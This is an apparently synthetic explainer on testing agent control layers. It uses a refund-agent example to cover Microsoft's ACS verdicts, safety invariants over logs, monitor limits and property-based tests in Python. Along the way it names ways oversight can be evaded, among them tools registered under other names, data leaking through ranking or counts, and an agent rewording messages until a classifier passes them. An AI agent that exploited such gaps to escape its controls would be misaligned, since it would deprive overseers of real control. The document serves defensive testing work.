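# Conformance testing of agent control layers, and what pass^k reliability scores mean

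## What is an agent control layer, and what does conformance testing check?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model reads a task, issues a tool call such as a search, a database update or a payment, reads the result and continues. An agent control layer is software outside the model that permits, blocks, holds or alters the agent's actions according to a policy. A conformance test checks whether an implementation follows its specification, and much of a control layer's specification concerns things that must never happen. Pass^k is a different kind of measurement, based on running the whole agent many times and counting successes. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k repeated trials, where each trial is one run on one task from a fresh starting state.

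### Between a proposed action and its effect

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's support agent that a parcel never arrived, and the model responds with a structured request to call the tool `issue_refund` for order 1042 and $140. No money has moved yet, because the model has only produced text. An ordinary program, called the host, has to parse the text, find the matching function and call the payment service. The host also runs the agent, consults the control layer if there is one, and carries out the layer's verdicts. A verdict is the layer's decision on one proposed action.

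An agent control layer sits between the model's text output and the resulting action, such as a payment. Agent frameworks do not supply one by default. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a practitioner's account of agents in regulated finance, contrasts these frameworks with conventional cloud systems, where every consequential request must pass through a gateway. An agent makes tool calls in the middle of its reasoning, with no built-in enforcement point between the model's decision and the tool's effect.

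The shop could instead write its refund rules into the model's prompt. In the launch post for its own control layer, Microsoft objects that this puts the rules in the same stream as user input, retrieved documents and possibly an attacker's text. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, add that a prompt relies on one fallible reasoner to both interpret the task and enforce its own limits. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) separates the two jobs in an experiment with a support agent and a company refund policy. Using the paper's system, Skilder, the agent retrieved the current policy in 29 of 30 trials. Following the prescribed order of remedies still depended on the model, so another scenario adds an external guard and checks that the guard stops the agent from acting too early.

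The system has five parts. The model proposes an action, the host runs the loop, and the policy is the written set of rules. A component that security engineers call the policy decision point evaluates the policy and makes a decision. The policy enforcement point, which is usually part of the host, acts on that decision. The decision point cannot stop an action by itself. The customer still gets the money if the host receives a denial and calls the payment service anyway.

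Existing layers differ mostly in how much information they use to make a decision. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes AgentSpec, a language for rules built from triggers, predicates and enforcement mechanisms, and Progent, which checks each tool call against symbolic policies over tool names and arguments. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), also keeps a graph of earlier messages, calls and results and evaluates its policy over that history. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) also distinguishes call checks from history-based checks. A layer can enforce a cap on one refund by checking only the call, but it also needs a stored history to enforce a cap on all the refunds in a session.

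### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS) on 2 June 2026 in *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals*. ACS is part of the company's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit and is still in public preview, so details may change. It is a decision component. The host calls it at fixed moments, named "intervention points" on Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* page, and passes it a snapshot, which is a complete description of the situation in structured data.

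| Intervention point | When the host calls ACS |
|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | before a session starts |
| `input` | after the host has assembled user or system input |
| `pre_model_call` | before the model receives a prompt |
| `post_model_call` | after the model has returned a response |
| `pre_tool_call` | before a tool runs |
| `post_tool_call` | once a tool result is available |
| `output` | before the final output goes out |
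| `agent_shutdown` | before the session closes |

ACS returns one of five verdicts. `allow` lets the host proceed, and `warn` lets it proceed while recording or showing a warning. `deny` requires the host to block the action. `escalate` requires it to send the action to an approval backend, which normally routes it to a human, and to block the action if no backend is available. `transform` gives the host an altered version of the material, such as a redacted message, to use in place of the original. The launch post has four verdicts and treats redaction as a separate effect, and the June announcement lists five checkpoints where the current documentation has eight intervention points. A conformance test therefore has to name the version it tests against. For example, a checker based on the launch post would reject a correct `transform`.

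Microsoft promises that the runtime is stateless, deterministic and fail-closed. Stateless means that it keeps nothing from one call that could influence a later verdict. Deterministic means that the same manifest (the file that binds policies to intervention points), snapshot, mode and dispatcher outputs produce the same verdict. Fail-closed means that after a runtime error, it returns `deny` with a reserved error reason and applies no transform.

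The words "dispatcher outputs" qualify the promise. A manifest can name annotators, which are helpers that contribute evidence before the policy runs, and dispatchers are the host code that calls them. An annotator may itself be a language model acting as a judge. If the judge labels a message suspicious on Monday and harmless on Tuesday, the verdict can change without breaking the promise.

Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* follows a single email tool through the system. The manifest binds one policy to the points before and after the tool call. The host passes the proposed recipient and message body to ACS. An ordinary message to a customer gets `allow`, and the host runs the tool. A message containing a tracking token gets `transform`, and the tool receives the body with the token redacted. A message to an external partner gets `deny`, and the tool never runs. When the tool runs, the host submits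 the result to ACS before returning it. The last exercise deliberately points the manifest's field for the tool's name at a path that does not exist, and ACS returns a denial with a runtime error reason.

The tutorial's policy also has a default verdict of `allow` for calls that match none of its rules. Failing closed applies to errors in evaluation, so it doesn't block these calls.

### A refund agent and its rules

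The support agent serves as the running example from here on. Its shop has four rules.

1. A refund above $100 needs a human approval. The approval is valid for one order and one amount, and it is good for a single use.
2. The refunds in one session may total at most $500.
3. A stop order ends all further refunds.
4. Any error means denial.

A refund of exactly $100 needs no approval. Approval for a $140 refund on order 1042 does not permit a $141 refund on that order, a $140 refund on another order, or a second $140 refund on the same order. A stop order invalidates any approval a supervisor gave before it.

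Suppose the host has already paid out $300 in a session when the model proposes paying $140 for order 1042. The host holds the call and builds a snapshot with the arguments, the running total, the state of the stop order and any approvals on file. It submits the snapshot to ACS at `pre_tool_call`. The amount is above $100 and has no matching approval, so ACS returns `escalate`. The host sends the request to a supervisor, who approves it. The host then pays, marks the approval as used and raises the total to $440. If the model next proposes another $80, ACS returns `deny` because the total would reach $520.

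After the supervisor's approval but before the payment, another refund may go through or a manager may issue a stop order. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) addresses this with a controller that compares the approval record with the current case at dispatch, because a process can follow every prescribed step and still have an approval that no longer fits the case. Millstone and colleagues require a system that resumes held work to tie the approval to every policy-relevant part of the request. Their released prototype can hold a call but never resumes one, so their published evidence covers only holding calls.

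A second complication is that ACS is stateless, so the host must include prior tool calls and approval status in the snapshot it passes in. The host keeps the running total, the list of used approvals and the stop order. Microsoft's *agt-policies*, the Python package that connects hosts to ACS, builds the snapshot with its budget counters and denies a call if a counter is malformed, but a well-formed counter can still be wrong. If the session has paid out $450 and the host reports $0, ACS will allow a $90 refund, as its specification requires, and the shop will have paid $540 against a limit of $500.

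### Three things to test

To check whether the refund rules hold, a tester can test the layer's code, the layer inside its host, or the whole system with a live model. A fault in one may not show up in a test of another.

The simplest conformance test checks only the layer's code. It gives the layer a snapshot and compares the verdict with the expected one, without involving a model or a payment service. Microsoft keeps conformance fixtures of this kind for its *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, which check that the .NET and Rust versions return identical verdicts for identical snapshots. These checks are useful but limited, because the versions for the different programming languages all share one core written in Rust, according to the project's README. A fault in the core would make every version return the same wrong verdict, and the comparison would still pass. Catching that fault requires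 an independent statement of the correct verdict.

To test the layer inside its host, the tester can replace the model with a script that issues chosen calls, and the payment service with a mock that records what reaches it. The tester can then check the payments as well as the verdicts, to find out whether the host reports the right total, obeys a denial and uses each approval only once. The same setup can test complete mediation, the condition that every relevant action passes through the control layer. The survey of access control notes that the enforcement boundary determines which operations are visible to a layer and which effects it can block. For example, a refund issued through a second route outside that boundary produces no verdict.

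Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists several ways a control layer can fail in practice. If no policies are loaded, it allows actions by default. A developer can import the governance module without configuring it and wrongly assume the agent is governed. A tool registered under an unexpected name escapes rules that match on names, so a refund function registered as `issue_credit` could bypass a rule about `issue_refund`. Tests of the decision code alone would not find these problems.

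The whole system includes the live model and its customers, real or simulated. Microsoft released an evaluation tool called ASSERT alongside ACS to test at this level. ASSERT turns a company's written policies into test scenarios and scores how the agent behaves in them. Only whole-system tests can show whether the agent still gets anything useful done, because a layer that denied every refund would satisfy all four of the shop's rules.

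### Conformance tests, benchmarks and proofs

A conformance test checks whether a running program meets a written requirement, so the requirement must be precise. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for the toolkit's older engine, is a good example, with numbered clauses and "MUST" wherever an implementation has no choice. One clause forbids a child policy from overriding a parent's denial, and a tester can turn that almost directly into a test.

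An engine can conform to the same document and still be unsafe. If a rule refers to a field that is missing from the context, its condition must evaluate to false without causing an error. If no rule matches, the default action applies, which is to allow unless the policy's author changes it. So if a policy keeps that default, its only rule denies refunds above $100, and the host omits the amount, a conforming engine must let the refund through. This breaks the shop's fourth rule, that any error means denial. Fixing it requires a different policy or a different specification, and more tests of the engine against the existing specification would not help.

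A benchmark measures how often an agent behaves in a given way on a set of tasks. Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two business systems for tracking work, using four models, with and without their control layer. They counted a failure when protected data entered the agent's context, when an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or when a forbidden change to the backend went through. In their main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% without the layer to 0.2% with it. The share of trials in which the agent fulfilled the request also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. In their weighted analysis, the rate of safe and useful completion rose by 21.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9.5 to 35.2. In four final answers, the model reconstructed an exact protected value that the layer had removed, as designed, before it reached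 the model's context.

A proof covers every case at once, but only in a mathematical model. The same paper proves, for example, that once the owner of the data has permitted a call, adding a well-formed restriction can never enlarge what the agent may do. This proposition rests on five conditions, including complete mediation and an agent identity that the agent cannot choose for itself. The paper states that its propositions "establish a conditional model, not code conformance". Because a programmer can implement a correct theorem incorrectly, the benchmark began only after the released code had passed its conformance tests. The paper also holds that success on the benchmark cannot make up for a conformance failure.

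The refund agent shows why that last claim holds even when benchmark results are good. Suppose a coding error makes the layer accept a session total of $590. A well-behaved model with ordinary customers may never propose a refund that takes the total past $500, so every trial would succeed despite the error. The benchmark would then measure the model's good behavior but barely test whether the layer enforces the limit when the model behaves badly, which is the layer's purpose.

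Repeating a test also reveals less about a deterministic layer than about a live model. A deterministic layer gives the same verdict on the same snapshot every time, so testing a $90 refund a thousand times reveals no more than testing it once. Testers learn more by changing the input, for example by trying one refund that brings the total to exactly $500.00 and another that brings it to $500.01. If the layer is wrong at $500.01, a single test there exposes the fault. The live model is stochastic, so given the same customer and the same order, it may check the delivery record in one trial and pay out immediately in the next. One success shows that the model can succeed but gives almost no information about how often it does, so testers need to repeat the trial. The host falls somewhere between the two. Each line of its code may be deterministic, but two refunds that arrive at nearly the same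 moment can be processed in either order, and a test that passes in one case may fail in the other.

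## Which safety requirements can be written as testable invariants?

To check the refund rules, a tester needs a log of what the system did and a condition that a program can evaluate on that log. The log is a time-ordered list of events such as proposals, approvals and payments. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every reachable state or every execution. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* expresses its five control invariants in a similar form, as predicates over a chain of events that belong to one customer case. Checking an invariant over a log requires identifiers that link its events. In the deployment behind that paper, tool-call logs existed, but nobody could trace them to their cases.

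### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models an execution as an infinite sequence of states. If a program stops, its last state is repeated forever. A property is a set of executions, and a program has the property if every execution it can produce is in the set.

A property P is a safety property if every execution that violates P has a finite beginning after which nothing can put things right. In symbols, with σ_i for the first i states of an execution σ:

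for every σ outside P, there is an i such that σ_i followed by β is outside P for every continuation β.

"No refund after a stop order" is a safety property. If a log contains a stop order and then a $20 refund, the violation happened at the refund, even if the shop later recovers the money.

P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has at least one continuation β that puts the whole execution in P. For example, the shop may require a supervisor to eventually answer every escalated refund. A request that has waited three weeks doesn't violate this requirement, because the answer could still arrive tomorrow, so no test that ends can refute it.

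Many ordinary requirements combine safety and liveness. "The shop pays every approved refund exactly once" forbids a second payment, which is safety, and requires that the first one eventually happen, which is liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a tester can split such a requirement and test the safety part on its own.

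Adding a deadline makes the other half testable. If the shop requires an answer within 30 minutes, an escalation at 10:00 with no answer by 10:31 is a violation that no later event can undo, so the requirement is now a safety property. The test needs timestamps from a clock the tester trusts and a log that runs past the deadline. A log that ends at 10:12 with no answer can't show whether the deadline was met.

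The shop also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. In the model of Millstone and colleagues, a trusted timeout process denies a held call once its deadline passes. If that process is down, the call stays on hold. The requirement that no money goes out without an answer is still met, but the requirement that the customer doesn't wait past the deadline is not.

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) describe a system where an agent must attach to every tool call a machine-checkable proof that the call preserves the conditions the parties agreed on. They prove, under stated assumptions, that a contract with a deadline will start either settlement or termination by that deadline. The proof doesn't cover completion, because an outside payment service may fail to finish the transfer.

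### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* identifies which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run and halting it just before a violation. Firewalls and operating-system kernels work this way. An agent control layer usually refuses or alters one action instead of halting the agent, but Schneider considers replacing a bad step with an acceptable one not materially different from halting.

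Such a monitor has access only to the steps so far and the step about to happen. It must therefore judge each execution on its own, without comparing it to others that might have occurred. If it rejects the beginning of an execution, it must also reject every longer version, because the program might have stopped there. And it must reject a bad execution after a finite number of steps. Every policy that meets these constraints is a safety property, so such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

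One of Schneider's examples bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it allows no messages to be sent in the second. A stop order works the same way. Policies that depend on a longer history, such as a cap on a session's refunds, are also enforceable, as Basin et al. (2012) note in their summary of Schneider's result.

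The converse does not hold, because some safety properties can't be enforced by any monitor. The 30-minute deadline is one of them if only a supervisor's reply counts as an answer, since the layer can block a payment but can't make a person reply or stop time from passing. If an automatic denial at 10:30 also counts, the host can meet the deadline by itself. A test may therefore find violations that the control layer could not have prevented, and the remedy may be to add another supervisor to the late shift.

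Schneider's analysis also implies that ruling out more executions never breaks a safety property. A layer that refuses every refund therefore passes all four of the shop's rules. To catch excessive blocking, a tester has to add a requirement with a deadline, for example that the host pays any $20 refund within one minute if the refund breaks no rule.

### The refund rules as conditions on a log

Four kinds of event are enough for the shop's rules:

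- `approve(order, amount)`: a supervisor approves a refund, through a channel the agent cannot write to.
- `pay(call, order, amount)`: the host sends a payment instruction.
- `error(call)`: something fails while the layer or the host processes the call, including a missing or malformed field.
- `stop`: a manager issues a stop order.

Each condition below must hold at every point in a session's log. Each example log breaks one condition and satisfies the other three.

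| Rule | Condition | A log that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval above $100 | For each order and each amount above $100, the payments of that amount on that order never outnumber the approvals for it. | `pay(c1, 1042, $140)` |
| 2. Session limit | The amounts of all payments so far add up to at most $500.00. | `approve(1042, $500.01)`, `pay(c1, 1042, $500.01)` |
| 3. Stop order | No payment comes after a stop. | `stop`, `pay(c1, 1042, $20)` |
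| 4. Errors deny | No payment for a call comes after an error in that call. | `error(c1)`, `pay(c1, 1042, $20)` |

The count in the first condition catches missing approvals, wrong amounts and reused approvals. For example, a second $140 payment on one approval breaks the condition because there are then two payments but only one approval. If the shop later allowed managers to lift stop orders, both counts would have to restart whenever a manager lifted one, because a stop order cancels earlier approvals.

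The tester checks the session limit by adding up the payments in the log. A host that misreports its running total can therefore cause the layer to apply the limit incorrectly, but it doesn't affect the tester's total.

It also matters when the host writes a `pay` event. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a payment module that registers each instruction before sending it and keeps the entry if the request times out, since an unacknowledged instruction may still produce a charge. If the shop logged only confirmed payments, a $140 refund that timed out and a successful retry would appear as one payment, although the customer might have received both.

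A small change in wording can let real harm through. Suppose the tester writes the first condition as "every payment above $100 has an earlier approval for the same order". This log satisfies it:

`approve(1042, $140)`, `pay(c1, 1042, $480)`

The total is below $500, no stop order is in force and no error has occurred, so all the tests pass even though the customer has received $340 more than the supervisor approved. If the tester adds a check on the approved amount but doesn't check that each approval is used only once, one $140 approval can cover three payments totaling $420.

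Millstone and colleagues' rule that an approval must cover every policy-relevant part of a held call would prevent the $480 payment. However, their prototype's record of a held call falls short of this rule because it includes parts such as the request's path and body but omits the query parameters and headers. If a system resumed calls from such a record and the refund amount was in a query parameter, the approval would not be tied to the amount.

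The stricter conditions also leave a gap. The agent can pay five refunds of exactly $100 on order 1042 without violating any of the four conditions. None of the refunds needs approval, so the agent can pay out $500 before any person has looked at the case. Ciliberto and colleagues treat this kind of gap as a failure of *adequacy*, their term for the assumption that whenever the records satisfy the written conditions, the world they describe is safe. Given a formal definition of "safe", someone can try to prove adequacy, but the shop has to judge whether the definition captures what it wanted.

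### Invariants from published systems

Published designs for agent control include much the same conditions. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes Antahkarana, an open runtime for agents. Its control component returns a verdict on each proposed action. If it allows the action, it issues a capability token, which is a signed grant for that action alone. The code that carries out actions rejects any action that lacks a token. In the formal model, time advances in discrete steps called ticks.

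| Requirement | A published formulation | Source | What a tester examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect without a matching permit | No action goes through without a matching, unexpired token from an allow verdict in the same tick (INV-1). | Soni | one log |
| Approvals are single-use | A token is good for one use (INV-5). | Soni | one log |
| Nothing happens after a stop | After a pause or kill arrives, the agent takes no action in any later tick (INV-4). | Soni | one log |
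| Errors deny | A failure in identity, policy loading or evaluation closes the path. | Millstone and colleagues | one log |
| Spending stays within a budget | The bill plus the cost of shutting down never exceeds the budget. | Ciliberto and colleagues | one log |
| An added restriction never widens authority | Once the owner's policy makes a call eligible, a further restriction cannot enlarge what the policy permits. | Millstone and colleagues | two decisions |
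| Rule order does not change the decision | The same matching rules give the same plan in any order. | Millstone and colleagues | two decisions |

The shop would need to check the timing in Soni's conditions before adopting them. INV-1 requires the verdict and the action to fall in the same tick, but a supervisor may approve a refund twenty minutes before it is paid. A host could still satisfy INV-1 by resubmitting the approved refund to the layer just before paying, so that a fresh verdict produces the token. INV-4 allows an action in the same tick as the stop. This hardly matters if a tick lasts a millisecond, but if it lasts a minute, the agent could send several refunds after the manager's order, violating the shop's own third condition.

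Soni checked INV-1, INV-4 and INV-5 over all 291 reachable states of a small model of the runtime. The model leaves out the learned component that scores how novel or risky an action is, although the control component relies on that score. If the scorer misjudges a harmful action and the verdict is "allow", INV-1 still holds, because it only guarantees that every action had a valid token, whether or not the token should have been issued.

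"Errors deny" also needs a companion rule for requests that match no policy. Millstone and colleagues deny a call unless one of the data owner's rules permits it, while Microsoft's tutorial policy allows such requests by default.

### A budget that leaves room to stop

"The bill never exceeds the budget" is a safety property, but it is a poor condition to enforce when costs can grow without any new action by the agent. Ciliberto and colleagues consider an agent that runs cloud jobs. Blocking the agent's next call does not stop the jobs already running, and shutting them down takes time, so once the bill reaches the limit, no available action can keep it from exceeding the budget.

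Their contract therefore sets aside the cost of a shutdown in advance. Let b be the bill so far, r an upper bound on the rate at which running jobs add charges, h the time to allow for a shutdown and B the budget. With t for the current time and d for the contract's deadline, the conditions are

b + rh ≤ B, and, while the contract is running, t + h ≤ d.

Suppose the budget is $1,000, the jobs cost at most $120 an hour and a shutdown takes at most half an hour. The reserve is then $60, so the bill may reach $940. If the bill is $900 and the agent asks to launch more jobs, raising the rate to $300 an hour, the reserve would grow to $150. The bill plus the reserve would be $1,050, which is over budget, so the agent cannot prove that the call keeps the contract, and the system doesn't run it. A check on the bill alone would have allowed the call, because $900 is under the budget.

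Once a shutdown begins, the condition stays true until the jobs have stopped. After u hours the bill is at most b + ru, and the time still needed is at most h − u. The sum is then at most

(b + ru) + r(h − u) = b + rh,

which was within the budget to begin with. The system also has to start the shutdown in time. If it checks the jobs every p hours, it can safely wait for another interval only if b + r(p + h) ≤ B. With a check every 15 minutes, it has to act once the bill passes $910.

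The reserve also helps testers, because a log in which b + rh exceeds B reveals a fault while the actual bill is still under the limit. This works only if r and h are true upper bounds. If the jobs take an hour to stop instead of half an hour, the recorded condition can hold even though the bill goes over the limit.

### Conditions that compare two runs

To check either of the last two requirements in the table of published invariants, a tester has to run the layer twice, changing the rules in between. Reading one log isn't enough, because each requirement is a comparison between two decisions.

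Rule order is the easier case. If one rule caps a refund at $100 and another at $80, a layer that takes the lowest cap gets $80 in either order, while a layer that applies the first matching rule might get $100. Millstone and colleagues combine most restrictions through operations whose results don't depend on order: they take the smaller of two caps, the fields that both lists permit, and the records that satisfy both conditions. The order of text masks can matter, because one mask can alter the text that another is meant to match. The paper sorts the masks into one fixed sequence, and its proof covers that procedure.

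The same operations explain why an added restriction cannot widen authority. Another cap cannot raise the minimum, and another list of permitted fields cannot enlarge the overlap. The claim does not cover an added permit rule, because that is a new grant.

A test that compares the returned rows can report a fault where there is none. Suppose the layer returns at most ten orders, and the agent sees orders 1 to 10. If an added rule hides order 3, the agent sees order 11 in its place. Order 11 is new to the agent, but the policy permitted it all along. Millstone and colleagues state their result for the policy's plan, so the new row does not contradict it.

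Noninterference requires that protected data not influence any visible output. If two executions differ only in a secret value, everything visible to the observer must be the same in both.

Suppose the shop keeps a hidden fraud score for each customer, and the control layer removes it from every record before the agent sees it. One log can show that the score was absent from what the agent received, but not that the score had no influence, because the backend may still sort orders by fraud score or shorten the list by dropping suspicious orders. Millstone and colleagues warn that counts, error messages, ranking and timing can all carry information after the protected field is removed, and they claim only that the removed value is absent from one execution.

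Schneider points out that whether information flows from one variable to another in an execution depends partly on what happens in other possible executions. Noninterference is therefore not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, and a monitor that sees only one execution cannot enforce it exactly.

Two runs can still refute the requirement. The tester sends the same calls twice, changing only the fraud score from 12 to 91. If the agent receives eight orders in one run and seven in the other, the score has leaked. If the outputs match, the result covers only those two scores and those calls, and another pair of scores might still produce different outputs. The comparison works best when a script replaces the live model, so that only the score varies.

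Designers can also enforce a stricter rule that can be checked from a single log. Schneider's rule against sending messages after a file read stops the program from passing on what it read, though it also blocks harmless messages. But when a shop refuses refunds to customers with high fraud scores, the refusal itself reveals something about the score. Before anyone can test for leaks, the shop has to decide how much a refusal may reveal.

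### Requirements that a log cannot settle

Some requirements concern rates, such as "the agent resolves at least 95% of cases correctly." No single execution can violate a requirement like this, so testing it takes repeated trials and statistics.

"Do not mislead the customer" is harder to test because nobody has a predicate that a program could evaluate on the message. "Your refund is on its way" may be accurate, or it may mislead a customer whose bank will take ten days to credit the money. Whether it misleads depends on facts outside the log and on what the customer takes the words to mean. This difficulty has little to do with the distinction between safety and liveness. The rule has the form of a safety requirement, since the harm has occurred at a definite point once the customer has acted on a misleading message.

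A tester can check some parts of a requirement exactly. For example, every amount in a message must match a payment in the log, and the agent may not write "refund sent" before a `pay` event. These checks catch some false statements, but not messages that mislead by omission.

For the rest, a classifier can make the judgment instead. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties to a contract agree on an "expert", such as a particular model with a fixed prompt, whose verdict counts as the truth. In their travel example, the agent may book only hotels the expert has rated at least 7 out of 10. The shop could likewise require a recorded verdict of "not misleading" for the exact text of each message before it goes out. This requirement is a safety property, and a tester can check it as easily as an approval.

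But the condition is now about the classifier's output, so if the classifier approves a misleading message, the system conforms and the customer is still misled. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording each verdict so that an agent cannot keep asking about the same item until it gets a better answer. In the shop's version, a reworded message would be a new item, so the agent could try different phrasings until one passed, and every step would conform. The messages that reach customers would then include the ones the classifier is worst at judging, so its accuracy on ordinary messages would be a poor guide to how often customers are misled.

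## How does a property-based test look for a violation?

People usually test a rule by writing examples by hand. For the refund layer, one example might be a $140 refund with no approval and the expected verdict `escalate`. These examples cover only the cases their author thought of. In a property-based test, the author states a condition once, and a program called the generator produces the inputs.

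The generator produces a random input, the test runs the code on it, and an oracle (the rule that decides whether a result is correct) checks the property. If the property holds, the test repeats with a new input. If the property fails, the testing library tries smaller versions of the input and keeps each one that still fails, a process called shrinking. It then reports the smallest failing input it found and saves it so that the next run can start with it.

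Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the goal as

for every x in X, pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)).

X is the set of possible inputs and f is the program. The precondition pre(x) picks out the valid inputs, and P is the property that relates an input to its output. X usually contains too many inputs to check them all, so the test checks the formula on a sample.

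Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a library for the programming language Haskell. *Etna* (Keles, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that their paper has twice as many citations as any other from its conference. Programmers have since written similar libraries for many other languages. Hypothesis, the main one for Python, was released in 2015, according to its creator's article in Increment, *In praise of property-based testing*. It tries 100 inputs per test by default.

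### Two tests for the refund layer

Suppose the refund layer has a function `decide` that takes a list of rules and an amount in cents. Each rule has an effect and a threshold, and matches any refund above that threshold. The shop's first rule becomes `Rule("escalate", 10_000)`. The intended behavior follows the scheme of Millstone and colleagues, in which a call starts as denied, a matching permit rule can make it eligible, and any other matching rule can only make the result stricter. If several rules match, the strictest one applies.

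The Hypothesis test below generates both policies and calls. It checks the two requirements from the previous section that involve comparing two decisions: reordering the rules must not change the decision, and adding a restriction must not allow the agent to do more.

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st
from refund_layer import Rule, decide

amounts     = st.integers(1, 50_000)     # $0.01 to $500.00, in cents
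thresholds  = st.integers(0, 50_000)
rule        = st.builds(Rule, st.sampled_from(["allow", "escalate", "deny"]), thresholds)
restriction = st.builds(Rule, st.sampled_from(["escalate", "deny"]), thresholds)
policies    = st.lists(rule, max_size=8)

STRICTNESS = {"allow": 0, "escalate": 1, "deny": 2}

@given(policies, amounts, st.data())
def test_rule_order(rules, amount, data):
    shuffled = data.draw(st.permutations(rules))
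    assert decide(shuffled, amount) == decide(rules, amount)

@given(policies, restriction, amounts)
def test_added_restriction(rules, extra, amount):
    before = decide(rules, amount)
    after = decide(rules + [extra], amount)
    assert STRICTNESS[after] >= STRICTNESS[before]
```

The definitions at the top are the generator, which Hypothesis builds from parts called strategies. `@given` makes Hypothesis draw values from these strategies and run the function on each draw. The second assertion fails if a new restriction turns a denial into an escalation or a permit, or an escalation into a permit.

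Neither test contains an expected verdict, so the test writer doesn't have to work out the right answer for a random policy with eight rules. Naziri and colleagues use the term "metamorphic" for an oracle that compares two related runs.

The second test can catch a fairly natural mistake, which is to treat any matching rule, not only a permit rule, as enough to make a call eligible. With this mistake, a refund that matches no rule is still denied. But if someone adds a rule to escalate large refunds, a large refund that no rule permits goes to a supervisor, who may approve it. The test can catch this only because the generator sometimes produces policies in which no permit rule matches. If every generated policy started with "allow everything" to keep the examples realistic, the test would always pass.

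### A failure before and after shrinking

Suppose the programmer has made a different mistake, and `decide` returns the effect of the first matching rule. The order test will soon fail. The middle column below shows what the failure might look like.

| | Before shrinking | After shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, in order | deny above $412.07; escalate above $93.50; allow above $12.20; escalate above $300.18; allow above $0.55; deny above $77.31 | allow above $0.00; escalate above $0.00 |
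| Refund | $268.44 | $0.01 |
| Verdict | `escalate` | `allow` |
| Shuffle | puts "allow above $12.20" first | swaps the two rules |
| Verdict after the shuffle | `allow` | `escalate` |

The long version proves that something is wrong, but a programmer reading it has six thresholds to consider, and the correct verdict, `deny`, doesn't appear in it. Shrinking removes whatever isn't needed to make the test fail. If the library drops the first rule, the two verdicts still differ, so it leaves that rule out. If it drops "escalate above $93.50", both orders give `allow` and the test passes, so it puts that rule back. Once it can't remove any more rules, it lowers the numbers. In the final version both rules match every refund and the amount is one cent, so the fault can't involve the $100 limit, and only the order of the rules can explain the difference.

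Saving the failure is easy for a deterministic layer because the same rules and the same amount will fail again until someone fixes the code. It is much harder for a whole agent, because a developer has to control or log the random parts of the run to reproduce the failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points this out and finds that current testing frameworks give little help with it.

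### What a hundred passing cases mean

How much a pass is worth depends on how often the generator produces an input that would reveal the fault. Let q be that fraction. One case misses the fault with probability 1 − q, and n independent cases all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. The probability of finding the fault is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With n = 100, a fault that 1% of cases trigger has a 63% chance of being found, and a fault that 0.1% of cases trigger has a 10% chance. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that a fraction q of cases trigger, a tester needs roughly 3/q cases, which is 300 for the 1% fault and 3,000 for the 0.1% fault. The cases also have to be new. A nightly build that always starts from the same random seed repeats the same hundred inputs, so ten nights test no more inputs than one.

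The shop's policy requires approval above $100. If the programmer types `>=` instead of `>`, the layer is wrong only at exactly $100.00, where it escalates a refund that needs no approval. The two tests above can't find this fault, so their q is zero, because the faulty layer still ignores rule order and still gets stricter when someone adds a restriction. The tester therefore adds a third property: with the shop's own policy and an empty session, `decide` must return `escalate` if and only if the amount is above $100.00.

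A generator that draws uniformly from the 50,000 possible amounts will rarely hit the one that exposes a violation. Another generator could draw uniformly half the time and otherwise pick one of five boundary amounts: $0.01, $99.99, $100.00, $100.01 and $500.00.

| Generator | q | Chance of finding the fault in 100 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 0.002% | 0.2% | about 150,000 |
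| half uniform, half boundary amounts | 10% | 99.997% | 29 |

The property and the code are the same in both rows, so "100 cases passed" can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how the cases are drawn. (Hypothesis does not draw whole numbers uniformly, so its odds would differ from both rows.) Weighting the boundaries leaves only half of the draws for everything else. It also works only for boundaries the tester knows about. If the code sends refunds above $250 through an older payment function, and the specification doesn't mention this, $250.00 won't be on the list of boundaries.

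A generator is sound if it produces only valid inputs, and complete if it can produce every valid input. Both generators in the table meet these two older standards, so the standards do not distinguish them. Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* that the distribution matters too, and their library, Basalt, lets a programmer prove facts about a generator's distribution. One of their examples generates a whole number by flipping a coin. Heads gives zero, and tails generates another number the same way and adds one. This generator can produce any whole number, but the probability of getting n is 1/2^(n+1), so half of its output is zero and a value above 30 comes up about once in two billion draws. If the shop's tester generated dollar amounts this way, the suite would in practice never try a refund that needs approval.

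This kind of skew is not easy to see from a generator's code. Ng and colleagues also examine a short, natural-looking generator for heaps, a kind of sorted tree, and prove that half of the heaps it produces are empty.

### When a filter removes the test

Many properties apply only to some inputs. For example, a tester may want to check that the layer allows a refund above $100 when a matching approval is on file. If the test generates refunds and approvals separately and discards the pairs that don't match, it keeps on average one pair in 40 million, given 1,000 open orders and 40,000 possible amounts above $100.

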